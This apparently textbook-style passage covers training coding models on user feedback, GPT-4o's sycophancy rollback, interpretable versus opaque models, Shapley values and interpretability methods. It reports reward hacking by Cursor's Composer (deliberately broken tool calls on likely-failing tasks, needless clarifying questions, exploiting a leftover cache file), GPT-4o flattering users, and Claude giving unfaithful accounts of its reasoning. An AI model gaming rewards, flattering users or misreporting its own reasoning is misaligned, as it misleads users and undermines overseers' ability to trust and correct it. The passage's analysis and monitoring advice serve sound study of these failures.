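A rejection shows that one particular suggestion was unwanted, but not what the programmer wanted instead. Policy gradient methods are a form of reinforcement learning that can work with this. For a policy that varies its actions at random, the policy gradient theorem gives the direction in which to change the parameters θ to raise the average reward:

∇J(θ) = E[∇ log π(a | s, θ) × R(s, a)].

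J is the average reward, s is the situation (here the state of the code), a is the action, and R is the reward it earned. π(a | s, θ) is the probability that the policy chooses that action in that situation. ∇ log π is the change in the weights θ that would raise this probability fastest, and E is the average over many situations and actions. The algorithm therefore needs only a record of what the model did and how users responded, not a formula for the users' behaviour.

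Suppose a policy with one weight w shows a suggestion with probability π = 1/(1 + e^(−w)). For a displayed suggestion, ∇ log π is 1 − π, which equals 0.5 when w = 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, an acceptance then raises w by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.0375, and a rejection lowers it by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.0125. No response leaves w unchanged. If users accept one suggestion in ten and reject the rest, ten suggestions lower w by about 0.075, and the model shows fewer of them. If users accept four in ten and reject the rest, w rises by about the same amount.

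The average in the theorem covers actions chosen by the current policy, but after an update, the existing records come from the previous one. Suppose the old model showed suggestion A 90 per cent of the time and B 10 per cent, while the new model shows them equally often. Engineers could correct the balance by counting each B in the old records five times and each A five-ninths of a time, but this also magnifies the effect of chance in the few records of B. If the old model never showed B, no correction can help because there are no records of B to count.

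To keep its training on-policy, Cursor therefore has to release each new version to users and record what happens. Jain reports that releasing a version and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours, while most language model developers released a new version every few months.

By Cursor's measurements, the resulting Tab model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28 per cent higher accept rate. If the old model made 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 250 and rejected 750, the new one would make 790, and users would accept about 253 and reject about 537. On these figures, the model improved mainly by leaving out suggestions that users didn't want. The figures don't measure whether programmers finished their work faster.

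### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer is Cursor's model for longer coding jobs. A programmer can ask it to fix a bug, and it reads files, edits code and runs commands until it has a result. Cursor first trains it in simulated coding sessions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) described a further stage in which it learns from real sessions, on the grounds that the user is much harder to simulate than the computer.

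Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version. Cursor's software converts the users' responses into rewards, and training adjusts all the model's weights. Before release, the company runs its test suites on the new version to check for significant regressions. If the results are good, it deploys the version and starts collecting data again. The process takes about five hours, so the data are fully or almost fully on-policy. The signal is still so noisy that each update needs a large batch.

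One of the test suites, CursorBench, consists of tasks from Cursor's own engineers. According to the company's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the median task requires changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 on two well-known public benchmarks. The requests are also shorter and vaguer, as real ones tend to be. The company regularly adds harder tasks, because a fixed test would gradually stop resembling what users ask for. However, outsiders cannot check the scores because the benchmark is internal.

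Cursor also ran an A/B test, giving different users the old and new versions over the same period. For Composer 1.5, it reported that edits remained in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and response delays fell by 10.3 per cent. Jackson and colleagues give no underlying rates or margins of error. If 80 per cent of edits had remained before, a relative gain of 2.28 per cent would raise the figure to about 82 per cent, which a test with roughly 4,000 independent edits per group could detect. With this much traffic, chance is therefore probably not the main concern. An edit can also remain because nobody has noticed that it is wrong.

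### Two reward hacks

Reward hacking means scoring well on the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose. Jackson and colleagues report two cases in Composer, and in both the model avoided a penalty for failing.

Composer calls tools to read files and run commands, and some of its calls are invalid. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls from the training data, so those calls could never earn a negative reward. Composer learned to make broken tool calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

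The Tab numbers can illustrate why, although Composer's actual rewards are different. Trying a task with a 10 per cent chance of success is worth −0.15 on average, while a broken call is worth 0 because it removes the example from the data. Training therefore makes an honest attempt less likely and other responses, including the broken call, more likely, since the probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1. This can happen without the model planning to deceive anyone. Trying a task with a 60 per cent chance of success is worth 0.35 on average, so the model keeps trying the easier tasks.

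This kind of hack can also make the company's statistics look better. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 90 per cent chance of success, and half are hard, with a 10 per cent chance. A model that tries every task succeeds at 50 per cent of them. If it breaks its tool call on every hard task and the company discards those examples, the recorded success rate rises to 90 per cent while the true rate falls to 45 per cent.

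Cursor fixed the problem by including broken tool calls as negative examples. In the illustration, a broken call would then earn −0.25, so an attempt worth −0.15 would be the better choice. Jackson and colleagues do not explain how they noticed the problem.

The other hack involved clarifying questions. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask a question instead of making a risky edit. This was harder to correct because a question is the right response when a request is ambiguous. But nothing in the reward would eventually have pushed the model back towards editing, and the share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise that share, but didn't publish the new formula. One way to do this would be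 to give a question credit for the result that follows the user's answer, minus a small penalty for the interruption. The model would then gain from a question that raises the chance of success from 10 to 60 per cent, but not from one that changes nothing.

Jackson and colleagues argue that a model has a harder time getting away with reward hacking among real users than in a simulation, because people with work to finish will object. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must improve the model. Both hacks occurred because the reward did not capture this. Users helped to some extent, since a broken call or a pointless question annoys somebody, but the company had to look at more than the reward to find the cause.

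Simulated training has produced hacks too. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the company created exercises by deleting a feature from a program and asking the model to rebuild it. In one case, the model found a leftover cache file and worked out from it how the deleted function had been declared. Cursor used AI agents as monitoring tools to find such cases. While training Composer 2, Cursor saw the model write long passages of reasoning in code comments, or use no tool except the terminal. It added further rewards for behaviour when needed. Each one corrects a known fault but also gives the model another score that it may learn to exploit.

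A single reward at the end of a long session also does little to correct one mistake. If the model makes hundreds of tool calls and one names a tool that doesn't exist, the error hardly affects the result. For Composer 2.5, Cursor applied self-distillation at the point of the mistake, training the model to act as it would have with a hint such as a list of the available tools.

### Learning one person's preferences

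A user's next message can serve as the hint. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, give the example of a user who wants only "yes" or "no" to the question of whether water is wet. The model answers yes and adds an explanation, and the user complains. The method puts the complaint into the prompt and recalculates the probability of each word in the original answer. The signal for each word is

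A = log(probability with the complaint / probability without it).

Suppose the probability of the word "yes" rises from 0.7 to 0.9, and that of the first word of the explanation falls from 0.6 to 0.1. Their signals are 0.25 and −1.79. A policy gradient update that uses these signals as rewards makes the answer slightly more likely and the explanation much less likely. The user does not have to press a button or give a rating. When the next message is unrelated, such as an arithmetic question after a request for an email, the signals are close to zero and the model hardly changes.

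Kleine Buening and colleagues first tested this on about 14,000 real conversations. The small model Qwen3-8B improved from 83.9 to 85.0 per cent on a test of following instructions, with small gains on the other main tests. The selected conversations were rich in feedback. With a random sample of the same size, the instruction score rose to 84.5, but the score on difficult maths and programming questions fell from 14.0 to 13.4.

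The researchers tested adaptation to individuals with simulated users. A language model played a person who liked short, casual, beginner-friendly summaries, and it also judged the results. It rated the adapted model's answers above the original model's in more than 85 per cent of comparisons after 50 interactions, and in more than 95 per cent after 200. In another test, the researchers reversed the user's preference after 250 interactions, and the model soon reversed its behaviour. A larger model learned three compatible preferences in turn, with 500 interactions for each, and kept the earlier ones, so it largely avoided catastrophic forgetting.

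Real people are less consistent than simulated users and give less useful feedback. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, compared simulated feedback with feedback from real users. They counted feedback as fully usable if it was about the answer, identified a problem, was specific and could be acted on. A language model applied these criteria and found fully usable feedback in 97.0 per cent of the simulated tasks but only 50.4 per cent of the real ones. Matching the two sets for type of task changed the figures only to 96.7 and 54.0 per cent. On that basis alone, 50 simulated interactions would provide about as much usable feedback as nearly 100 real ones, and many people will not reply at all. The win rates therefore show that the method can learn a steady preference quickly, but they do not show how quickly it would learn a real person's preferences.

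Personalisation also requires deciding how widely to apply a lesson. In one message, a user might correct a fact, ask for a kitchen analogy and request a poem on another subject. Li and colleagues treat the correction as something every good answer needs, the analogy as a preference that fits only some situations, and the poem as nothing to learn from. For Qwen3-8B, these three types made up 19.4, 42.9 and 37.7 per cent of the feedback from real users. Applying all of it to everyone would mostly spread individual tastes and irrelevant requests.

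Their method trains two LoRA add-ons. One learns general corrections, and the other determines whether each finished answer needs an optional refinement. With simulated feedback, this raised the combined score of Ministral3, a model with 14 billion weights, from 49.8 to 53.2. Training corrections and preferences together in one add-on raised it only to 51.1, so nearly two thirds of the gain was lost. Real feedback produced smaller improvements on some measures. For example, the win rate against the answers users had originally received rose by only about one percentage point.

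Hostile users remain a risk with both methods, and this risk is one reason developers keep weights fixed. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method cannot by itself distinguish well-meant feedback from manipulation. Keeping each person's updates in a separate add-on would confine the damage to that person's copy of the model.

### When feedback rewards pleasing

Even sincere feedback can train a model to behave in unwanted ways. In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The updated model was sycophantic, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains as single-mindedly pursuing human approval. It flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

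OpenAI had trained this version with several reward signals, including a new one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A thumbs-down often identifies a real fault, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes this signal and other changes in the update together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It presented this as an early assessment and did not publish a test that isolated the effect of the buttons.

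An example with invented numbers shows how user approval, though a useful signal, can make a reward favour flattery over honesty. Suppose an honest but unwelcome answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.3 for user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval counts for 10 per cent of the reward and quality for the rest, the honest answer earns 0.75 and the flattering one 0.54. At 40 per cent, the honest answer earns 0.60 and the flattering one 0.66. The order changes when approval accounts for one third of the reward.

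OpenAI's checks did not stop the release. Its standard tests looked good, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The A/B test also looked good, because the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. But that test relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as the training, so it could easily share the same bias. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' positive signals, which it later called the wrong decision.

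OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it saw that the model was not behaving as intended, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before releases, and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the A/B results are good.

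Cursor's measure, whether an edit stays in the code, is probably harder to raise through flattery because bad code eventually fails. Advice about a quarrel or a career has no such test. The longer a mistake takes to show, the more the user's immediate reaction depends on how the answer made them feel.

### How a system can change what it learns from

Users can react only to what a system shows them. Suppose the Tab model learns that users accept a certain kind of suggestion 20 per cent of the time, and stops showing it. If a team's coding style later changes and the true figure rises to 40 per cent, the model receives no data showing the change. Showing such suggestions occasionally at random would solve the problem, much as random noise helped AlphaZero to try neglected moves. If the rate were still 20 per cent, a thousand trials would lose 1,000 × 0.05 = 50 points of reward. At 40 per cent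 they would gain 150 points, and training would bring the suggestion back.

A system can also change the people who give the feedback. Suppose 70 per cent of its suggestions are correct and a careful programmer accepts only those. With the Tab rewards, the average reward is 0.7 × 0.75 − 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.45. After months of mostly good suggestions, the programmer stops checking and accepts everything. The average reward rises to 0.75, although the suggestions are no better. Training also no longer favours correct suggestions, because wrong ones receive the same reward. A chatbot could have a similar effect if people became used to praise and began to give neutral answers a thumbs-down.

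These effects could follow from the way the reward works, but neither company has measured them. OpenAI came closest to describing one in its first statement on the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. It planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

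That should help when people regret an answer they liked at first. It helps less if their standards have changed, because they will judge their satisfaction by the new standards. A system trained to raise long-term satisfaction could even score well by making people easier to satisfy. To check for this, an operator could randomly assign a small group of users to an older, fixed version for several months, then ask both groups to rate the same answers. If their ratings differ, the newer system has probably changed how its users judge.

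### Signals an operator should watch

The reward is the least informative number to watch, because training raises it whether or not the product improves. Several other signals can show that something has gone wrong.

| Signal | Warning sign | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| **Share of edits, questions and silence** | One keeps rising or falling | The reward favours avoiding a type of action |
| **Examples left out of training** | Their share rises, especially on hard tasks | Failures are escaping the penalty |
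| **Approval compared with later results** | Approval rises but lasting edits or correct answers do not | The model pleases more, or users check less |
| **Feedback per account** | A few accounts supply much of it | Somebody may be steering the model |
| **Comments from expert testers** | Several find the model's behaviour odd | No existing test measures the problem |

An operator should compare each new version with a fixed older one as well as with its immediate predecessor. A model updated every five hours can go through 33 versions in a week. If each version scored 0.2 percentage points lower than the last on some test, no single drop would look significant, but the total loss would be 6.6 points.

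Stored sessions also need protection. Cursor reported in *An update on our recent security incident* (November 2026) that an attacker had obtained a key it had issued to a supplier. According to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension Incident*, the attacker used the key to copy records of coding sessions, some of which contained passwords or other credentials. Any company that trains on its users' sessions has to hold similar records, so it should remove credentials before storing the records and delete the records once they are no longer needed for training.

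When a feedback signal turns bad, the operator has to stop the updates before restoring an old version. OpenAI's rollback took 24 hours, and in that time a system updated every five hours could release four more versions, each trained partly on users' reactions to the faulty one.

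## Choosing a readable model or explaining an opaque one

OpenAI had to observe GPT-4o's behavior after release to discover that an update had made it flatter people, because nobody can read such a habit in the model's weights. With some kinds of model, people can find such a fault before anyone uses the model by reading its decision rule. A team building a decision system can choose a readable model, or it can choose an opaque one and add a method for explaining its outputs. A medical project from the 1990s shows how much this choice can matter.

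### The pneumonia model

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes a project that trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks did best at ranking patients by risk, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one set of records, against 0.77 for logistic regression. Yet the team decided that the networks were too risky to use.

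The warning came from a less accurate method that learned written rules. According to one of its rules, asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true in the records, because hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment there worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home could have denied asthma patients the intensive care that kept their death rate low.

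The networks had learned from the same kind of records, so the team concluded that they had picked up the same asthma pattern, although nobody could point to it in the weights. The team knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but worried more about similar errors that nobody had spotted. Pregnant women, for instance, might also receive more aggressive care and so appear to be at lower risk than they were. The team chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single negative weight that anybody could see and change.

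A silent trial would not have revealed the fault. The asthma patients would still have gone to intensive care and mostly survived, so the low-risk predictions would have looked correct.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more flexible readable model on data from 14,199 of these patients. It adds up a separate score for each feature and for a few pairs of features:

g(risk) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

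Here β₀ is a constant, g converts the probability of death into a total score, and each f is a function that a doctor can view as a graph. Age, for example, contributes −0.25 for patients under 50 and about 0.35 for those aged 85 and over. The model has 46 graphs for single features and 10 for pairs of features.

One graph again showed asthma lowering the predicted risk. A doctor can delete the graph or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. The records contain little information about asthma patients who went without intensive care, so the size of the increase has to come from medical judgement.

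The graphs also revealed problems nobody had been looking for. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to lower the risk, perhaps for the same reason as asthma. Heart rate was recorded as 0 for 91 per cent of patients, because the data used 0 for "normal or not measured", and no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. If a hospital later connected the model to a monitor that reported a healthy rate of 75, the heart-rate part of the score would not be based on any data from patients with recorded rates in that range.

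### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should build readable models for high-stakes decisions from the start. The usual explanation of an opaque model is a simpler model that imitates it. If the imitation were perfect, Rudin points out, nobody would need the original. If it agrees with the original 90 per cent of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the people who receive them can't tell which.

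Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial model that American courts use in parole and bail decisions. It does not include the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to factor that in themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know this. The model needs more than 130 items of information about each person. If staff mistype 1 per cent of them at random, about 73 per cent of forms will contain at least one error.

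According to Rudin, a list of three rules learned from data, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS. This suggests that COMPAS's complexity doesn't make it more accurate, though it doesn't show that either model is accurate enough to help decide who goes free. Rudin sees a commercial obstacle to replacing COMPAS, since a company can hardly charge for each use of three rules that anybody can apply.

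### The case for tools that work for unknown reasons

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. Some philosophers of medicine conclude that hospitals should judge an opaque model as they would a drug, by testing whether it works, because a less accurate model misses more diagnoses even if it is easier to read. Convincing explanations have also led surgeons to harm patients. They long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that the theory was false. On this view, a hospital should compare a system with current practice in a trial and then use it only for the decision that the trial covered.

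This side also argues that the asthma prediction in the pneumonia case was correct for patients who receive the usual care, and that the mistake was to use it to decide who should receive that care. A readable model can even encourage such mistakes, because people easily take a sensible-looking graph as evidence of a cause.

The model was predicting something other than what the hospital needed to know, and the pneumonia team noticed this only because they could read a rule. They had wanted to run a clinical trial, but they kept the networks out of it because the trial itself could have harmed patients. The comparison with drugs is also imperfect, because aspirin will be the same molecule next year but a model that passed its trial may become less accurate as patients and treatments change.

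A model that is more accurate in tests may not lead to better decisions about patients. Suppose doctors alone are right 80 per cent of the time, an opaque model 92 per cent and a readable one 90 per cent. If doctors follow the opaque model in half of all cases, regardless of whether it is right, their decisions will be right 86 per cent of the time. If they follow the readable one in nine cases out of ten, that rises to 89 per cent. But the readable model can also lead to worse decisions than the opaque one if its clear explanations persuade doctors to accept bad advice.

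One way to choose between a readable model and an opaque one is to ask whether acting on a prediction changes the outcome used to judge it. If a model looks for tumours in scans and every patient later has a biopsy, a good trial can largely show whether the model is reliable. When a model decides who gets treated, as in the pneumonia case, past outcomes can be misleading, and a readable rule is worth some loss of accuracy.

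### What readability costs in accuracy

On tables of meaningful features, such as medical or loan records, choosing a readable model often sacrifices very little accuracy. Caruana and colleagues compared several methods on pneumonia deaths and on a much larger set of records about hospital readmissions within 30 days.

| AUROC | Pneumonia | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| **Logistic regression** | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
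| **Graphs for single features and pairs** | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| **Random forest** | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| **Boosted trees** | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The model made of graphs had the best score on pneumonia and was 0.0002 behind boosted trees on readmission. The old neural network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same pneumonia data, so it scored roughly the same as the model made of graphs. In 2025 Sven Kruschel and colleagues compared seven models of this additive type with seven standard methods on twenty tabular data sets, and also found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability.

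Rudin adds that readability can improve accuracy. When she helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed set of data. The team gained much more by reading the results, finding errors in the data and correcting them.

However, these comparisons define "readable" generously. A doctor can look through 56 graphs, but the readmission data had thousands of features, so that model is hard to follow for the same reason as the spam filter with fifty thousand words.

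Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains for images, but argues that developers can build some readability into an image network without losing accuracy. Her group worked on a network that classifies a bird by comparing parts of its photograph, such as the beak, with parts of training photographs. A person can see which training beak the network matched, but not why it scored the two beaks as similar.

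No readable model writes text or code nearly as well as a large language model. A bank could still limit the opaque part of its system by using a language model only to extract facts from an applicant's letter, such as an illness that caused missed payments. A readable rule would then use those facts to score the applicant. A clerk can check the facts against the letter.

### Shapley values

Suppose the bank uses an opaque model anyway, and the model gives an applicant a default probability of 0.9. Shapley values divide the difference between this probability and a baseline among the applicant's features. Lloyd Shapley devised the method in 1953 to divide a group's gains among its members.

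In this example, feature A is missed payments and feature B is the debt ratio. The software replaces one or both with typical values and runs the model again. The output is 0.2 with neither of the applicant's own values, 0.5 with A alone, 0.3 with B alone and 0.9 with both. Adding A first raises the output by 0.3, from 0.2 to 0.5, and adding it after B raises the output by 0.6, from 0.3 to 0.9. A's Shapley value is the average of these increases, 0.45. For B, the increases are 0.1 and 0.4, so its Shapley value is 0.25. The two Shapley values add up to 0.7, the difference between 0.2 and 0.9.

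With n features, the value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S have the applicant's own values. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. The 46 features in the pneumonia data form about 70 trillion sets, so software usually works from a sample or uses a shortcut for a particular type of model.

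The applicant learns from this that missed payments raised the predicted risk more than the debt ratio did, compared with typical values. It doesn't tell them what to change. To see why, compare the bank's model with another one that gives the same Shapley values:

| Applicant's own values used | Bank's model | Other model |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither** | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| **Missed payments only** | 0.50 | 0.65 |
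| **Debt ratio only** | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| **Both** | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Suppose the bank refuses anybody who scores above 0.6. If an applicant reduces their debt ratio to a typical level, the bank's model gives them a score of 0.5, and they get a loan. With the other model, they score 0.65 and are refused. The explanation is the same in both cases, but advice to pay off debt would help only the applicant scored by the bank's model.

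The values also depend on the baseline, so comparing the applicant with successful applicants instead of typical ones would give different numbers. The values describe only how the model behaves. In the pneumonia model, asthma would correctly receive a negative value, but a patient could easily take this to mean that asthma protects them.

### Explanations that misled

Replacing some features and keeping others can produce people who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of credit history. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues exploited this weakness by building a classifier that classified real people by race alone, but detected artificial cases and classified them by an unrelated feature. Two widely used explanation programs, one of them based on Shapley values, often identified the unrelated feature as the important one. A developer could use the same method to hide a model's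 discrimination.

Explanations can also mislead unintentionally. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, so a linear imitation could rely on race to make up for its poor fit. Her argument means that a model can reproduce another's outputs fairly well while using different features, but it doesn't rule out racial bias in COMPAS.

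For images, a common explanation is a saliency map, which highlights the areas that most affected the result. Rudin shows two for a photograph of a Siberian husky, one with the evidence for "Siberian husky" and one with the evidence for "transverse flute". They look almost the same, because both mostly follow the edges of the dog. Anybody who saw only the husky map would probably think the network had good reasons for its answer.

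An operator can test an explanation by changing the supposed cause in the input and running the model again, as the bank did when it erased the stamp from its scans. If the output stays the same, the explanation is probably wrong or incomplete.

### Tracing a sum inside a language model

Circuit tracing goes further and tries to follow the computation between input and output. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied it to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Because single neurons are hard to interpret, the team trained a replacement model with 30 million features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. For a given prompt, they drew a graph of how these features influenced one another and the answer. The graph describes the replacement model, so they tested the graph by changing the same features in the original model.

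When the researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph led from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. They then suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, and the original model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the size of the answer and another works out its last digit. An estimate in the nineties and a last digit of 5, for example, would leave only 95. But when the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1.

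Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing them. Claude's explanation describes a valid method and reaches the right answer, so a reader would have no reason to doubt it.

The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it showed only a small fraction of the computation. Anthropic estimates that a person needs a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words. Nanda and colleagues recovered nearly all of what their modular-addition network did, but nobody has done this for a language model.

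In one medical example, a man had fatigue and swollen ankles, and Claude chose chest pain as the most useful symptom to ask about. The question was sensible because chest pain would help distinguish heart failure from a possible heart attack. The researchers found features for both conditions, but couldn't tell from the graph whether the model had compared them.

### Reading words the model has not written

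A newer method is quicker to apply. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, which turns a model's internal state at a given layer into a list of words. It asks which words the model would become more likely to write, now or later, if that state changed slightly. The researchers averaged the effect over a thousand prompts to obtain one matrix per layer,

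J = E[∂h_final/∂h],

where h is the list of numbers that makes up the state at that layer and h_final is the corresponding list at the last layer. Multiplying h by J and applying the model's usual final step gives a score for every word.

Suppose h contained only the numbers 3 and 1. If each unit of the first adds 2 to the score for "Mars" and each unit of the second adds 1 to the score for "red", then "Mars" scores 6 and "red" scores 1, so the lens lists "Mars" first. On one real question, the lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive layers. "Mars" was a step towards the answer, though it appeared in neither the question nor the answer.

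The researchers also replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representation of "Spanish" with that of "French" while it processed a Spanish passage. When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered "French", but it continued the passage in Spanish. One part of the model can therefore misreport what another part is doing. Something similar may explain the mistaken account of the sum.

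In another test, the model read fabricated search results, and the lens showed words such as "fake" and "injection" that did not necessarily appear in the model's reply. The lens could therefore help people monitor models for hidden problems, but Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that it is sufficient. It can show only concepts that fit into a single token, lists them without showing how they relate, and gives mostly unreadable results for about the first third of the model's layers. The model can also carry out well-practised behaviour without using the representations the lens draws on.

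Anthropic published invited comments from outside researchers as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Neel Nanda, who worked on the modular-addition network and now leads a team at Google DeepMind, reproduced the core findings on another company's model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He expects the lens to be good at suggesting hypotheses but less useful for confirming them, with many false positives. He is also cautious about experiments in which removing words linked to being tested made a model behave worse. The intervention might only stop the model from writing those words, which would change the rest of its answer.

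Dehaene and colleagues point out that people also invent explanations of their own thinking. In choice blindness experiments, participants fail to notice that a researcher has switched their choice, and give reasons for choosing the option they rejected. A doctor's stated reasons may be no more faithful than Claude's account of the sum, so it would be inconsistent to accept the doctor's reasons without question and dismiss Claude's account.

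### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Unlike an explanation given after a sum is done, these steps can help the model reach its answer, but the model doesn't always use them. Anthropic found that when Claude needed the square root of 0.64, it wrote that it was calculating the square root of 64, and the features matching that step were active inside it. When it needed the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers could find no trace of. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to produce steps that led to the hinted result.

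In another 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions and measured how often models mentioned a hint that had changed their answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25 per cent of these cases, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent.

A model's written reasoning is more reliable when the model needs it to reach the answer. A model can perform only a limited number of steps before it produces the next word, so on a long problem it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Researchers can test whether it uses those results by changing a number halfway through and letting the model continue. If the final answer doesn't change, the model did not depend on that number. Nanda expects monitoring of written reasoning to become less reliable as larger models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. In September 2026, OpenAI reported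 that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra.

### Which method answers which question

A customer who is refused a loan usually wants to know what would have to change to get approved. The bank can answer by rerunning the model with realistic changes, such as a lower debt ratio, and reporting which ones lead to approval. It should also say how long that answer will hold, because retraining may change the model's threshold before the customer has paid off the debt.

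An engineer who wants to know why a model fails on certain cases can use Shapley values for a few hundred failures to see which inputs those failures have in common. In a language model, the lens or the written reasoning can suggest where to look. These are only leads, so the engineer still has to change the suspected cause and check whether the failures stop.

| | Question | Best starting point | Main danger |
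|---|---|---|---|
| **Customer** | What would change the result? | Rerun the model with realistic changes | A later version gives another answer |
| **Engineer** | What causes these errors? | Shapley values, circuit tracing or the lens, then an intervention | A plausible cause that has no effect |
| **Auditor** | Does the rule contain anything harmful? | A readable model, or targeted tests of an opaque one | Faults that nobody thought to test |

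The auditor's question is the hardest because it includes faults that nobody has suspected yet. With a readable model, the auditor can go through the whole rule, as Caruana and colleagues did. With an opaque one, the auditor can test particular suspicions, for example by changing an applicant's sex and nothing else. That test misses a model that infers sex from a first name or a job history, so the auditor also has to compare error rates between men and women on real cases, which the developer shouldn't choose. This comparison doesn't require an explanation of the model's decisions.

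## Checking a solution that nobody can follow

An auditor can compare a credit model's error rates for men and women without following the model's reasoning. This check leaves considerable doubt, because the next applicant may be unlike anyone in the sample. In mathematics, a check can remove almost all doubt about a solution, even one that nobody understands.

### Hard to find, easy to check

Suppose somebody has to find two whole numbers, both greater than 1, whose product is 1,022,117. Trying the primes in order (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) gives the answer at the 169th attempt. Anyone given the answer, 1,009 and 1,013, can confirm it with one multiplication. The multiplication is a verifier, a procedure that checks a proposed solution regardless of how it was found, whether by an opaque model or a lucky guess. Much of the encryption on the internet depends on this difference in difficulty,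 since computers can quickly multiply numbers with hundreds of digits but have no publicly known way to factor the product in a reasonable time.

Checking is harder when the claim is that no solution exists. One puzzle is to colour every whole number from 1 to some limit red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour. This is possible up to 7,824, and a computer can quickly check a proposed colouring. It is impossible up to 7,825, but proving that means ruling out all 2⁷⁸²⁵ colourings. *Truth Without Comprehension* (Yu and Jia, 2025) describes the 2016 computer proof, a record of about 200 terabytes that takes a computing cluster about two days to recheck. Nobody could read it, but a fairly simple program can test every step.

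### What Lean checks

Formal proofs extend this kind of checking to mathematics in general. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) gives David Hilbert's roughly century-old definition of a proof as a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from two earlier statements, A and "if A, then B". For example, if a list contains "4 divides 12" and "if 4 divides 12, then 2 divides 12", the next statement can be "2 divides 12". A checker can confirm this step from the form of the statements alone, without understanding division.

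Mathematicians almost never write formal proofs, because they are so long. The de Bruijn factor is the ratio of a formal proof's length to that of the human version (the blog Computational Complexity, 2026). Thomas Hales's proof of the densest way to stack spheres filled a few hundred pages, and its formal version took about half a million lines. If the original had 300 pages of 40 lines each, the factor would be about 42.

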